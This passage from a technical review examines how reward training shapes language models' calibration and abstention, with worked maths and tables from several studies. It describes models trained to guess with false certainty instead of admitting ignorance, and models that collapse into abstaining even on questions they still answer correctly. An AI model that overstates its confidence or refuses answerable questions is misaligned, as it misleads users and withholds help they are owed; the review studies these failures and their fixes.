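Kalai and colleagues prove that under right-or-wrong grading, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the answer. Abstaining always scores 0. Some answer must be right, so at least one possible answer has a nonzero chance of being right and therefore an expected score above 0. For an unknown birthday, a guess has an expected score of only 1/365, or 0.0027, but that is still higher than the score for abstaining. The result also covers models that can search the web, because guessing remains the best choice when the search finds nothing.

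This describes the best strategy, but training may not reach it. The model learns to guess only from groups that contain a correct guess. If five of the eight answers are guesses, about one group in 73 contains a correct guess for an unknown birthday, compared with about three in four for a multiple-choice question with four options. A model would therefore stop abstaining much faster on multiple-choice questions, although the guessing could then spread to birthdays. A penalty for wrong answers can make abstaining the better choice.

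### Why answers become more certain

Right-or-wrong rewards also change how a model spreads probability over its answers. Take a set of questions on which a calibrated model finds one answer 70% likely and another 30% likely. Each question concerns a different person, so memorising one answer doesn't help with the next. If the model gives the likelier answer with probability *c*, its expected reward is

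0.7*c* + 0.3(1 − *c*) = 0.3 + 0.4*c*

The reward rises steadily with *c*, from 0.58 at *c* = 0.7 to 0.70 at *c* = 1, so training pushes the model to give the more likely answer every time. The cross-entropy loss on the same questions is lowest at *c* = 0.7 and grows without limit as *c* approaches 1.

After the reward training, the model's sampled answers are right 70% of the time instead of 58%. However, it now gives each of them a probability of 100%, so its probabilities no longer help identify the 30% that are wrong.

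The same push toward certainty is harmless for slips. If a model counts letters correctly in 70% of its tries on every question, training it to always give the right count raises both its confidence and its accuracy to 100%. But right-or-wrong rewards can't limit this push to slips, because half-known facts also produce groups of answers with a mix of ones and zeros as rewards.

Ma and colleagues trace overconfidence to the same source. They argue that a reward for correctness alone is highest when the model puts all its probability on a single correct response. Their proof shows only that this is one of the optimal solutions, since any mixture of correct responses scores equally well. Certainty about a correct response isn't a calibration error, but as they also point out, it does harm when it carries over to similar questions that the model gets wrong.

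### Calibration before and after training

The best-known comparison comes from calibration plots OpenAI published in 2023 for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. Kalai and colleagues reprint them as an example of a model that was well calibrated after pretraining but not after reinforcement learning. But OpenAI used human feedback to train GPT-4, so the plots don't isolate the effect of right-or-wrong rewards.

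In a more recent experiment, Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, with GRPO on mathematics problems and tested it on the 2024 AIME, a competition with only 30 problems. The model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, while its accuracy improved more slowly. Its overconfidence, measured as expected calibration error (ECE) over only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

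Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on questions whose answers depend on two paragraphs. They removed one paragraph from a third of the examples and both from another third, so the model often had to guess. They then asked it to state its confidence on this task and six others. The last column shows the chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one, where 0.5 means confidence does not help tell them apart.

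| Test | Training | Share right | ECE | Right ranked above wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained task | None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Trained task | Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Six other tasks | None | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Six other tasks | Right-or-wrong reward | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |

Damani and colleagues conclude that ordinary reinforcement learning hurts calibration, although expected calibration error (ECE) fell on the trained task. A model that always claims 100% confidence has an ECE equal to its error rate, which would be 0.37 on the trained task and 0.46 on the others. The measured ECEs match these values exactly, so the trained model was probably claiming near-certainty throughout. Its ECE fell on the trained task as its accuracy rose, which doesn't mean that it became better at judging its answers.

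The model still had some information about its errors. On the trained task, the probabilities of the answer's tokens ranked right answers above wrong ones 72% of the time, although they were far too high on average.

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, compared three ways of training the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B on the same data. They used supervised training on correct answers with the cross-entropy loss, GRPO, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. For open questions, they measured confidence by asking the model whether its answer was correct and reading the probability of "Yes".

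| Training | Share right | ECE | Right ranked above wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Xie and colleagues write in their abstract that GRPO and DPO degraded the reliability of confidence, but the ECE fell under both, and only DPO made the ranking worse. They attribute the lower ECE to the gain in accuracy. The released model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment is better evidence of how to repair calibration than of how reward training damages it.

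In one test, the model looked up a trivia question whenever its confidence was below a chosen threshold. When the threshold was raised from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions the released model looked up rose only from 25% to 31%, because its confidence was nearly always close to 0 or 1. After supervised training, the same change raised the share from 2% to 84%, so the developer could choose how cautious the model should be by setting the threshold.

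The 2026 study *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* likewise found that GRPO improved accuracy more than supervised training did, but left models overconfident. Its explanation is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses a model already produces. If all of a model's sampled answers express near certainty, training has no cautious ones to reward.

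### Refusals lost in training

Rewards for checkable answers can also reduce how often a model says "I don't know". Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four open models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. Every question came with an instruction to answer "I don't know" if the model didn't know, but that answer earned nothing on a solvable problem. They then tested the models on unsolvable problems, such as ones missing a necessary number.

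Refusals fell in all four models. On one set of unsolvable word problems, the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B refused 30% of the time before training and 8% afterwards, and the other three models ended at 1% or less.

Song and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unsolvable ones and gave a reward of 1 for refusing those. The refusal rate on the word problems rose to between 79% and 85% for three of the models, but only to 4% for the smallest. Accuracy on solvable problems usually fell by a few points, and by up to 10 points on one small test.

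This repair teaches models to recognise a defective question, not their own ignorance. If a problem is solvable but too hard for the model, guessing still earns more reward than abstaining. The same training also raised the refusal rate on unanswerable factual questions to as much as 99%. But all the answerable test questions were mathematical, so the models might also have refused factual questions they could answer.

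*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models abstain on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. In one, a user wants to know how much medicine to give a dog and states the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight. The paper measured abstention at each stage of training in Tülu 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy after each stage. Supervised training and preference training mostly increased abstention, except on questions with missing context, where supervised training sharply reduced it. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers then lowered abstention.

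In the study's headline result, two models tuned for reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. This result is less useful for judging what rewards teach, because the developers trained both models on examples of reasoning and not directly with rewards.

These two models often expressed doubt in their reasoning but still gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but fail to abstain. At least some of the lost refusals are therefore due to what the models learned to output, rather than an inability to recognize unanswerable questions.

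### When people or models judge the answers

Many requests have no answer key, so developers have people or other models choose the better of two responses. A *reward model* can learn to predict these choices and supply the reward, or DPO can train the language model on the pairs directly.

If judges favour confident wording even slightly, training can magnify the preference. Xie and colleagues give the DPO loss for one pair of responses as

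loss = −ln σ(β ln [*r*(preferred) / *r*(rejected)])

Here *r* is the factor by which a response's probability has changed since the start of training, β is a constant that the developer chooses, and σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)). Suppose judges see a confident and a hedged version of the same answer, and 70% prefer the confident one. The average loss is lowest when σ equals 0.7, which requires β ln(ratio) = ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85, where the ratio is the confident version's *r* divided by the hedged version's. With β = 0.1, a common setting, the ratio is about 4,800. A model that hedged 99 times out of 100 before training would then hedge only about 2 times out of 100. Real training may stop well short of this optimum, but the loss does not require confident wording to match the chance of being right.

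The evidence that judges favour confident wording is mostly indirect. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite earlier findings that human feedback can make models more sycophantic, so that their confidence follows the user's beliefs rather than their own chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues warn that models used as graders sometimes accept a confident wrong answer as correct.

Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B. The base model and a version with supervised training were fairly well calibrated, while a version also trained with DPO was clearly miscalibrated. This fits their theory, which predicts calibration only for models trained with a proper scoring rule, though it doesn't rule out that other training could produce it too.

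Preference training doesn't always discourage abstention, as the Tülu 3 results show. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) found the same in OLMo 3 7B, another open model with published stages. Preference training increased both its refusals and the number of its claims supported by a reference source. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers then raised the share of supported claims further. The effect on abstention probably depends on whether the judges, or the people who assemble the pairs, prefer an honest refusal to a confident error.

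### Reward training without overconfidence

Some overconfidence comes from the way GRPO computes advantages. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-4B to forecast the results of biology experiments, such as whether disrupting a gene would strongly affect a cell. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual result, which is a proper scoring rule. GRPO still produced badly overconfident forecasts, with an ECE of 0.29. When they removed the division by the standard deviation from the advantage calculation, the ECE was 0.04. PPO and RLOO, which don't use this division, did equally well.

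Dividing by the standard deviation can make training favour exaggerated forecasts. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening, and the model makes a group of two forecasts, 0.8 and 0.9. The forecast of 0.9 scores better by 0.12 if the event happens, and 0.8 scores better by 0.69 if it doesn't. On average, the honest forecast of 0.8 scores better by 0.2 × 0.69 − 0.8 × 0.12 = 0.04. After the division, the better of the two forecasts always gets +1 and the worse one −1, no matter how large the gap between their scores. The forecast of 0.9 then has an average advantage of 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6, so training favours it over the honest one.

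Even without the division, a right-or-wrong reward doesn't favour abstention. In the birthday example, the lucky guess would get +0.875 and each abstention −0.125. Refusals still fell when Song and colleagues trained their models with PPO.

Models that reason at length can be better at stating their confidence. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with their ordinary instruction-tuned counterparts on six sets of questions. In 33 of the 36 comparisons, the reasoning model was better on every measure of calibration. Greater accuracy doesn't explain this. On one set of factual questions, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 was right 57% of the time and its ordinary counterpart 64%, but GLM-Z1 was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.21 compared with 0.25.

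Yoon and colleagues credit the way these models reason, which includes trying alternatives and going back over earlier steps. Calibration got worse when they removed these parts of the reasoning, and it improved in ordinary models that received examples of such reasoning in the prompt. Right-or-wrong rewards may therefore improve calibration indirectly, by encouraging a model to check its work, even though they don't score its confidence.

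This seems to conflict with the near-constant certainty that Damani and colleagues found, but the models and prompts differed. Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter base model on a single task. Yoon and colleagues tested finished models with about 32 billion parameters and told them to reason about their confidence before stating it, forcing this step when some models skipped it. Even then, one of the better-calibrated models, R1-Distill-Qwen, rarely stated a confidence below 55%.

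## Can a penalty for wrong answers teach a model when to abstain?

Under a right-or-wrong reward, a guess can gain a point but never lose one. A *three-way reward* adds a penalty for wrong answers. It usually gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −λ for a wrong answer, where the developer chooses the penalty λ. Abstaining is then the best choice on hard questions, but training doesn't always lead a model to that choice. In two studies from 2026, some models abstained on almost every question, including ones they could still get right.

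### The break-even confidence

Suppose a model's chance of being right is *q*. The expected score for answering is

*q* − λ(1 − *q*) = (1 + λ)*q* − λ

Abstaining scores 0, so answering is better when *q* is above the *confidence threshold*

*t* = λ/(1 + λ)

This is Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow, who wrote a 1970 paper on when a recognition system should reject an input instead of classifying it. The table gives the threshold for three penalties and the expected score for answering at three levels of confidence.

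| Penalty λ | Threshold *t* | Score at 50% | Score at 80% | Score at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 | +0.6 | +0.9 |
| 3 | 75% | −1 | +0.2 | +0.8 |
| 9 | 90% | −4 | −1 | +0.5 |

A model that is 80% sure should answer at the first two penalties and abstain at the third. For an unknown birthday, any penalty above 1/364 makes abstaining better than guessing.

The threshold is the lowest confidence at which a model should answer, so a calibrated model's answers will usually be right more often than the threshold. The calibrated model from the first section gave 100 answers each at 50%, 80% and 95% confidence. With λ = 3, it should answer only the 200 questions where its confidence is 80% or 95%. It then gets 175 right (87.5%) and scores 100 points, whereas answering all 300 would score 0. The overconfident model would answer the same number of questions but score only 20, because just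 65 of its 100 answers at 80% confidence are right.

### The cause of the doubt drops out

Chow's rule depends only on *q*, so a 20% chance of a slip counts the same as a 20% chance of ignorance. Suppose λ is 9 and a model has an 80% chance of answering each of two questions correctly. One is about a fact the model half knows, and the other is a letter-counting task on which it slips one time in five. Answering either question has an expected score of −1, so under the rule the model should abstain from both.

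But as in the earlier comparison, voting helps only with the slips. The majority answer from five independent tries has an expected score of +0.42 on the letter-counting task, but still −1 on the half-known fact. The rule is correct for a single answer, but it doesn't determine whether the model should try again or look something up before abstaining.

During training, a model can raise its score under the penalty either by abstaining more or by getting more answers right.

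### Early results with fixed penalties

Two methods from 2025 train language models directly on three-way rewards. TruthRL, by Wei and colleagues, uses λ = 1, which sets the threshold at 50%. Reinforced Hesitation, by Mohamadi, Wang and Li, trains a separate model for each penalty.

In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) report that TruthRL reduced false answers without causing runaway refusal. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) summarise more mixed results for Reinforced Hesitation in *Honesty Is a Race*. One penalty made a model abstain too much for a while before it recovered, and a harsher one made it abstain on every question. Mohamadi and colleagues interpreted the temporary excess as the model learning where to abstain.

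A fixed penalty also trains a model for only one confidence threshold, but different uses need different thresholds. A quiz player might accept answers that are 50% likely to be right, while a doctor might want 95%. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trained the open model Qwen3-4B-Base with TruthRL's reward and then asked for different levels of reliability in the prompt. The model's abstention rate hardly changed, as expected after training with a single threshold.

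### How a model can stop answering

Che and colleagues explain how training on a three-way reward can fail even though the reward itself is sound. In their simplest case, a model first decides whether to answer. It answers with probability *a*, which it computes from an adjustable score *v* as *a* = 1/(1 + e^(−*v*)). The expected reward is *a* times the expected score for answering, and its gradient for *v* is

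*a*(1 − *a*) × [(1 + λ)*q* − λ]

The bracket has the right sign, because it is positive exactly when *q* is above the threshold. But the factor in front of it shrinks as answers become rare, from 0.25 when the model answers half the time to 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand tries. At that rate, 99.2% of groups of eight samples contain no answer, so the model learns nothing from them.

Developers often add an *anchor*, a penalty for drifting away from the original model, and one might expect it to prevent this. The usual anchor is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the new and old probabilities of the responses that the model now gives. If *v*₀ is the original score, the strength of the anchor's pull is

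*a*(1 − *a*) × (*v*₀ − *v*)

The pull back towards answering contains the same factor, so it and the reward gradient both approach zero as the model stops answering. If the original model answered 88% of the time, the pull is 0.50 when the trained model answers half the time, but only 0.009 when it answers once in a thousand tries.

The anchor also penalizes total abstention only slightly. For the same model, the divergence is ln(1/0.12), or 2.1. Developers multiply this by a coefficient that Che and colleagues put between 0.001 and 0.05, so a model that never answers loses at most about 0.1 points per question. If the anchor averaged over the original model's responses instead, the anchor's penalty would grow without limit as the probability of answering approached zero, so the model would keep giving some answers.

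### What a collapse requires

Vanishing gradients alone only slow learning down. In the theory, a collapse also needs three conditions, and removing any one of them prevents it:

- Answering every question loses points on average, because the model's average accuracy is below the threshold.
- The decisions for different questions depend on shared settings with a limited range, so the model can't adjust each decision separately.
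- Abstaining is an action that the model chooses during training.

For example, suppose λ is 4.5, so the threshold is 82%. A model has a 25% chance of being right on each of 80 hard questions and a 95% chance on each of 20 easy ones. Its expected score for answering is −3.1 on each hard question and +0.7 on each easy one. If the model follows Chow's rule, it answers only the easy questions and averages +0.15 points across all 100, compared with −2.4 if it answers everything.

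If a single setting controls how often the model answers, the hard questions outweigh the easy ones, and training lowers the setting for all questions. The average reward rises from −2.4 towards 0, which looks like progress to the developer. If each question had its own setting, training would raise the settings for the easy questions, and the model would come close to Chow's rule.

Che and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, the loss shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/time. The model can recover if it learns to separate easy questions from hard ones, but this can take an extremely long time because it rarely answers and so has little to learn from.

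### A collapse on questions the model still knows

They tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, with trivia questions and a threshold of 82%. In the training mix, 80% of the questions were ones the model got right 15–35% of the time, and 20% were ones it got right at least 90% of the time. The model had to start each response with either an answer token or a refusal token, so the researchers could read off its exact probability of answering.

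The researchers tracked 500 easy questions that were not in the training data. In all three runs, the median probability that the model would answer them fell from 100% to less than 1% within ten training steps, and it was still close to zero after 8,000 steps. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it was right 94–97% of the time, so it had not lost the knowledge.

A control experiment removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, and the median probability of answering the easy ones stayed at 100%. Because nothing else differed between the paired runs, this is strong evidence that the reward signal from the hard questions had made the model abstain on the easy ones.

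A single run with the larger Qwen2.5-7B also collapsed within ten steps, and it didn't recover until between steps 6,300 and 7,900. By the end, the median probability of answering an easy question was back at 100%, but the average was 65%, so the model was still abstaining on some of them.

The set-up made a collapse likely, because Che and colleagues chose the mix so that answering everything would lose points. The model also had to use its first token to decide whether to answer, before working on the question. Their proofs don't cover an ordinary language model, in which the same parameters control both the decision and the answer. The experiments show that such a model can still collapse, but not how often this would happen with a typical training set.

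### How normalisation changes the penalty

The trivia runs used a training method that omits standard GRPO's division by the standard deviation. With the division, the model may learn a different threshold from the one the developer chose.

The table shows the advantage of a single answer in a group of eight samples when the model abstains in the other seven.

| Penalty λ | Right answer, no division | Wrong answer, no division | Right answer, with division | Wrong answer, with division |
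|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.88 | −0.88 | +2.65 | −2.65 |
| 4.5 | +0.88 | −3.94 | +2.65 | −2.65 |
| 9 | +0.88 | −7.88 | +2.65 | −2.65 |

A larger penalty increases the standard deviation by the same factor as the gap between the wrong answer and the group's average, so dividing by the standard deviation cancels the increase. The average push towards answering is then proportional to *q* − (1 − *q*), or 2*q* − 1, which is positive whenever *q* is above 50%. Every penalty therefore acts like λ = 1, so at λ = 4.5 the threshold for answering falls from 82% to 50%.

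This happens only while answers are rare. When a group contains many answers, the division changes how fast the model learns but keeps the right threshold. For questions where *q* is between 50% and 82%, training therefore makes the model answer more if it rarely answers and less if it often does. According to the theory, a model with a separate setting for each question would settle at an answer rate on the order of one in *G*, where *G* is the group size. Its answer rate on these questions would then depend on how many samples the developer drew, rather than on the penalty.

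Some developers skip groups in which all samples score the same and replace them with new ones. Che and colleagues show that this doesn't prevent a collapse either. Each training step has more effect but needs proportionally more samples, so the reward's expected effect per sample is unchanged.

### A race between improving and giving up

In the theory above, the model's accuracy stays fixed or changes slowly. Bottman and Oblomkov studied what happens when accuracy improves during training. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on school mathematics problems from GSM8K. The model had to end each response with a number or "I don't know". The reward was +1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know", and −λ for a wrong or unreadable answer.

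Before training, 70.1% of the model's answers were right. Answering and abstaining therefore give the same average reward when the penalty is 0.701/0.299, or 2.34. The researchers trained the model for 100 steps with penalties below and above this value, then tested it on 500 other problems.

| Penalty relative to break-even | λ | Threshold | Runs | Share of problems abstained on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
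| ¼ | 0.59 | 37% | 2 | 1% and 3% |
| 0.8 | 1.88 | 65% | 1 | 3% |
| 1.25 | 2.93 | 75% | 1 | 6% |
| 4 | 9.38 | 90% | 2 | 99% or more |

The original model abstained on 2% of problems. At the highest penalty, the trained models abstained on every problem that the original had solved in all eight tries, although they should have answered those problems under Chow's rule. At the lower penalties, they made the opposite mistake and answered most problems on which the original model's success rate was below the threshold. The penalty mainly affected whether the models answered at all, rather than which problems they answered.

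The run with the penalty at 1.25 times break-even is the most informative. The model started at 70% accuracy, below the 75% threshold, so abstaining earned more reward on average and we would expect a collapse into abstention. But its accuracy on the training problems it answered passed 75% within 40 steps, and from then on answering earned more. At four times break-even, accuracy also improved, to 80% in one run and 77% in the other, but it stayed below the 90% threshold, and the model stopped answering between steps 40 and 80.

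Bottman and Oblomkov therefore describe the outcome as a race between accuracy and abstention. While accuracy is below the threshold, training makes the model answer less often, but the answers it still gives are practice that raises its accuracy. If accuracy passes the threshold while the model still answers often, the model recovers. If the model stops answering first, it also loses the practice that was raising its accuracy.

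Much of the gain in accuracy was probably real improvement, not just the result of abstaining on hard problems, because accuracy rose from 71% to 79% in one of the runs at the lowest penalty, where the model hardly ever abstained. In the run at 1.25 times break-even, the model was also somewhat selective about when it abstained. It did so on 11% of the problems that the original model had solved at most five times in eight, and on 1% of the others.

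### Testing the race with a lottery

The clearest evidence for the race comes from a logic task in which a 3-billion-parameter model had to say whether a statement followed from a set of rules. Answering "it follows" earned a fixed reward even without a valid proof. Answering "it doesn't follow" earned a different reward, but only if the model listed everything that did follow and a program accepted the list. When a statement didn't follow, the model therefore faced a choice like the one between abstaining and answering, because one option was safe and the other earned a reward only if the work was correct.

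The control runs replaced the program with a reward that was given at random for "it doesn't follow", as often as the original model's lists had been correct. Both gave the same average reward at the start, but only the program gave more when the lists improved.

Bottman and Oblomkov set the payments so that an attempt was worth 95% as much as the safe option. All four runs with the program drifted towards the safe option at first and then came back, and after 160 steps they gave the honest verdict on 68–85% of the statements that didn't follow. All four lottery runs collapsed to 1% or less. In nine matched pairs of runs that started below break-even, all nine lottery runs collapsed, while five of the runs with the program survived, two collapsed and two were undecided.

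Close to the threshold, the outcome depends partly on chance. At 93% of break-even, one of two runs with the program survived and the other was undecided after 100 steps. The researchers fitted a simple model of the race and used it to forecast results on a harder version of the task before running that version. The forecast gave each run with the program a 4–13% chance of surviving, and none of the three did.

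The school mathematics problems had no lottery control, so the race is a plausible but untested explanation there. If it is correct, the effect of a penalty should depend on whether a model's errors come from slips or ignorance. Practice can raise accuracy on mathematics, but a model's chance of knowing a birthday it has never seen stays the same throughout training, as in the lottery. A penalty that is slightly too high might therefore do no lasting harm on tasks with slips but cause a collapse on factual questions. The developer wants the model to abstain on facts it doesn't know, but the model may also stop giving the facts it does know, as it did in the trivia experiment.

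### Stating the threshold in the prompt

One alternative to a fixed penalty is to state the confidence required to answer, *t*, in each prompt and set the penalty to *t*/(1 − *t*). An earlier attempt by Wu and colleagues (2025), called Explicit Risk Thresholding, failed because the model behaved much the same whatever threshold the prompt gave.

He and colleagues blame the division by the standard deviation. Most groups contained only one or two different rewards. If six answers in a group are right and two are wrong, the division gives each right answer +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73, whether the threshold is 10% or 90%. The size of the penalty changes these values only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare.

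Their method, RLEC, removes the division. Without it, the penalty is 9 at a threshold of 90% and 99 at a threshold of 99%, so a few prompts with high thresholds can dominate training. RLEC therefore multiplies all three rewards by (1 − *t*)^*b*. Because this scales every reward for a given prompt equally, it doesn't change when answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining. The exponent *b* rises from 0 to 1 during training, so by the end a right answer receives a reward of 1 − *t* and a wrong one receives −*t*.

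He and colleagues trained two open models, Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, on 30,000 questions, half from competition mathematics and half from a version of the paragraph questions that Damani and colleagues used. The thresholds ranged from 0 to 90%. Across eight tests, raising the threshold from 10% to 90% increased the smaller model's abstention rate from about 19% to 49%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still below the requested 90%. When they put the division back, the threshold again had no effect on the model's behavior.

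The next table shows how well the larger model met the requested accuracy threshold on five of the tests. The shortfall is how far the accuracy of its answers fell below the threshold, or zero if the model met it, averaged over ten thresholds from 0 to 90%. A model that answered every question wrongly would have a shortfall of 0.45.

| Test | Right when it must answer (RLEC) | Shortfall, right-or-wrong reward | Shortfall, RLEC |
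|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 78.6% | 0.014 | 0.003 |
| AIME 2024 (hard mathematics) | 27.3% | 0.221 | 0.000 |
| GPQA (science) | 47.1% | 0.108 | 0.072 |
| AA-Omniscience (facts) | 20.0% | 0.265 | 0.209 |
| SimpleQA Verified (facts) | 8.3% | 0.372 | 0.368 |

The model gets most questions wrong on both AIME and AA-Omniscience. RLEC removed the entire shortfall on AIME but only about a fifth of it on AA-Omniscience. On SimpleQA Verified there was almost no change. RLEC made the model abstain more on factual questions, which reduced the number of wrong answers, but the answers it still gave were far less reliable than the prompt required.

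He and colleagues suggest that errors on tests like SimpleQA more often come from missing facts, which leaves less room for this kind of control. If so, the penalty works worst for errors of ignorance, where abstention is most useful. Another possible explanation is that the training data contained mathematics problems and questions with supporting paragraphs, but no questions to answer from memory. Training on such questions as well would show which explanation is right.

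On the AIME problems, the smaller model responded to differences of a single percentage point in the threshold. At low thresholds it withheld many wrong answers and almost no right ones. It still responded sensibly at thresholds up to 95%, beyond the range used in training.

It is less clear that *b* needs to change gradually, since the final test scores were broadly similar for all the settings. However, the abstention rate fluctuated sharply during training with *b* fixed at 0, and the model barely distinguished the thresholds with *b* fixed at 1.

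### Raising the penalty in stages

The race suggests another fix, which is to start with rewards that favour attempts and make them stricter once the model has improved. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this on the logic task. They first trained a model only on answers that the program could confirm, which raised its success rate from 66% to 77%. They then switched to rewards under which an attempt by the original model was worth 92% as much as the safe option. In three runs, the share of honest verdicts stayed at or above 67%. When they trained the original model with these rewards from the start, the share fell to 4–15% and was only 20–47% after 160 steps.

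Their rule is to tighten the rewards once the model succeeds often enough for attempts to be worthwhile under the new ones. For abstention, this would mean starting with a small penalty λ and raising it as accuracy improves. In the school mathematics runs with the lowest penalty, accuracy reached 79%, which would support a penalty of up to 0.79/0.21, or about 3.8, compared with 2.3 for the original model. Both are far below 9.4, the penalty at which the model stopped answering, so raising the penalty in stages would help only to the extent that practice makes the model more accurate.

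If a lenient first stage eliminates "I don't know", the model may be slow to learn it again, because the factor *a*(1 − *a*) is just as small when a model nearly always answers as when it nearly always abstains. In one logic run, the safe option did return after the rewards changed, but nobody has tested this schedule on abstention.

KARL, another method from 2026, also separates an exploration stage from the stage that teaches abstention. Bottman and Oblomkov report that its developers did this after finding that a fixed three-way reward led the model to abstain too much early in training and keep doing so. Che and colleagues propose a more radical change, in which the model always answers during training and reports its confidence. The developer applies a confidence threshold for abstaining only after training.

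### Why some runs succeed and others collapse

How the model's average accuracy compares with the threshold explains much of the difference between the reported successes and failures. In the trivia experiment, average accuracy was about 46% after a correction for grading errors, and the threshold was 82%. The school mathematics model started at 70% accuracy. It collapsed with a threshold of 90% but recovered with one of 75%, which was near enough for practice to raise its accuracy to that level.

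TruthRL's threshold is only 50%. Che and colleagues argue that its training data probably also kept average accuracy high enough, for instance because the model could consult retrieved documents. Dividing by the standard deviation replaces every penalty with 1, which does no harm when λ is already 1. TruthRL's results therefore don't show that the same method would work with a higher threshold. The results of Reinforced Hesitation are consistent with the race, since training recovered under one penalty and collapsed under a harsher one.

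RLEC includes thresholds of up to 90% without collapsing, which may be partly because it mixes them with lower ones. Averaged over that mix, answering every question is better than always abstaining if the model is right more than about 58% of the time at the start of the schedule and 41% at the end. With a fixed threshold of 90%, it would have to be right more than 90% of the time.

The apparent result also depends on the length of the run. The school mathematics runs stopped after 100 steps, whereas the 7-billion-parameter trivia model needed more than 6,000 to recover. A rising average reward isn't enough to show that a model is improving, because the reward also rises towards zero when the model stops answering. Developers can tell the difference by tracking how often the model answers and sometimes forcing it to answer.

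Developers can also change the mix of training questions. In the earlier example, with accuracies of 25% and 95% and a threshold of 82%, answering everything would score better on average than always abstaining if at least 82 of every 100 questions were easy. According to the theory, this would prevent a collapse, but it would leave at most 18 questions in 100 from which the model could learn to abstain.

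## Can a model be trained to state its confidence accurately?

Che and colleagues propose that a model answer every question and state its confidence. Training a model to do this needs a reward that scores the answer and the confidence together. The reward has to encourage honest probabilities without also encouraging wrong answers. Damani and colleagues proposed such a reward, called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards).

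### Scoring the answer and the report together

RLCR takes the right-or-wrong reward and subtracts the Brier penalty. If *p* is the stated confidence and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

reward = *y* − (*p* − *y*)²

If the answer's true chance of being right is *q*, the expected reward simplifies to

*q*² − (*p* − *q*)²

The report affects only the last term, which is zero when *p* = *q*. The table shows three possible reports for an answer with a true chance of 0.6.

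| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0.95 | 1.00 | −0.90 | 0.24 |

Exaggerating from 0.6 to 0.95 gains 0.16 when the answer is right but costs 0.54 when it is wrong.

The reward doesn't encourage the model to answer wrongly on purpose and report 0. That report would be accurate, but it would earn exactly 0, whereas an honest attempt earns *q*² on average. For any report *p*, a right answer also earns 2*p* more than a wrong one. If the model has to choose between an answer with a 60% chance of being right and one with a 30% chance, honest reports earn 0.36 and 0.09 on average, so it should give the likelier answer.

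The same reward can be derived from the three-way rewards of the previous section. Suppose the developer draws a confidence threshold *t* at random between 0 and 1, and the model counts as answering whenever its reported confidence is above *t*. A right answer earns 2(1 − *t*), a wrong one −2*t* and an abstention 0. Averaged over all thresholds, a report of 0.6 earns 0.84 for a right answer and −0.36 for a wrong one, as in the table. Apart from the factor of 2, the rewards at a given threshold are the same as RLEC's at the end of its schedule, so RLCR in effect trains for every threshold at once. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* that other positive weightings of the thresholds also make honest reports the best choice and never reward a deliberate error.

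### Results on the trained task and on others

Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B once on 20,000 of the paragraph questions described earlier, from the HotpotQA collection, and once on 15,000 mathematics problems. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with it, and finally a confidence between 0 and 1. They left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which Bereket and Leskovec had found to cause overconfidence.

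| Training questions | Reward | Share right, trained task | ECE, trained task | Share right, other tasks | ECE, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs | Right-or-wrong | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Paragraphs | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | Right-or-wrong | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Mathematics | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

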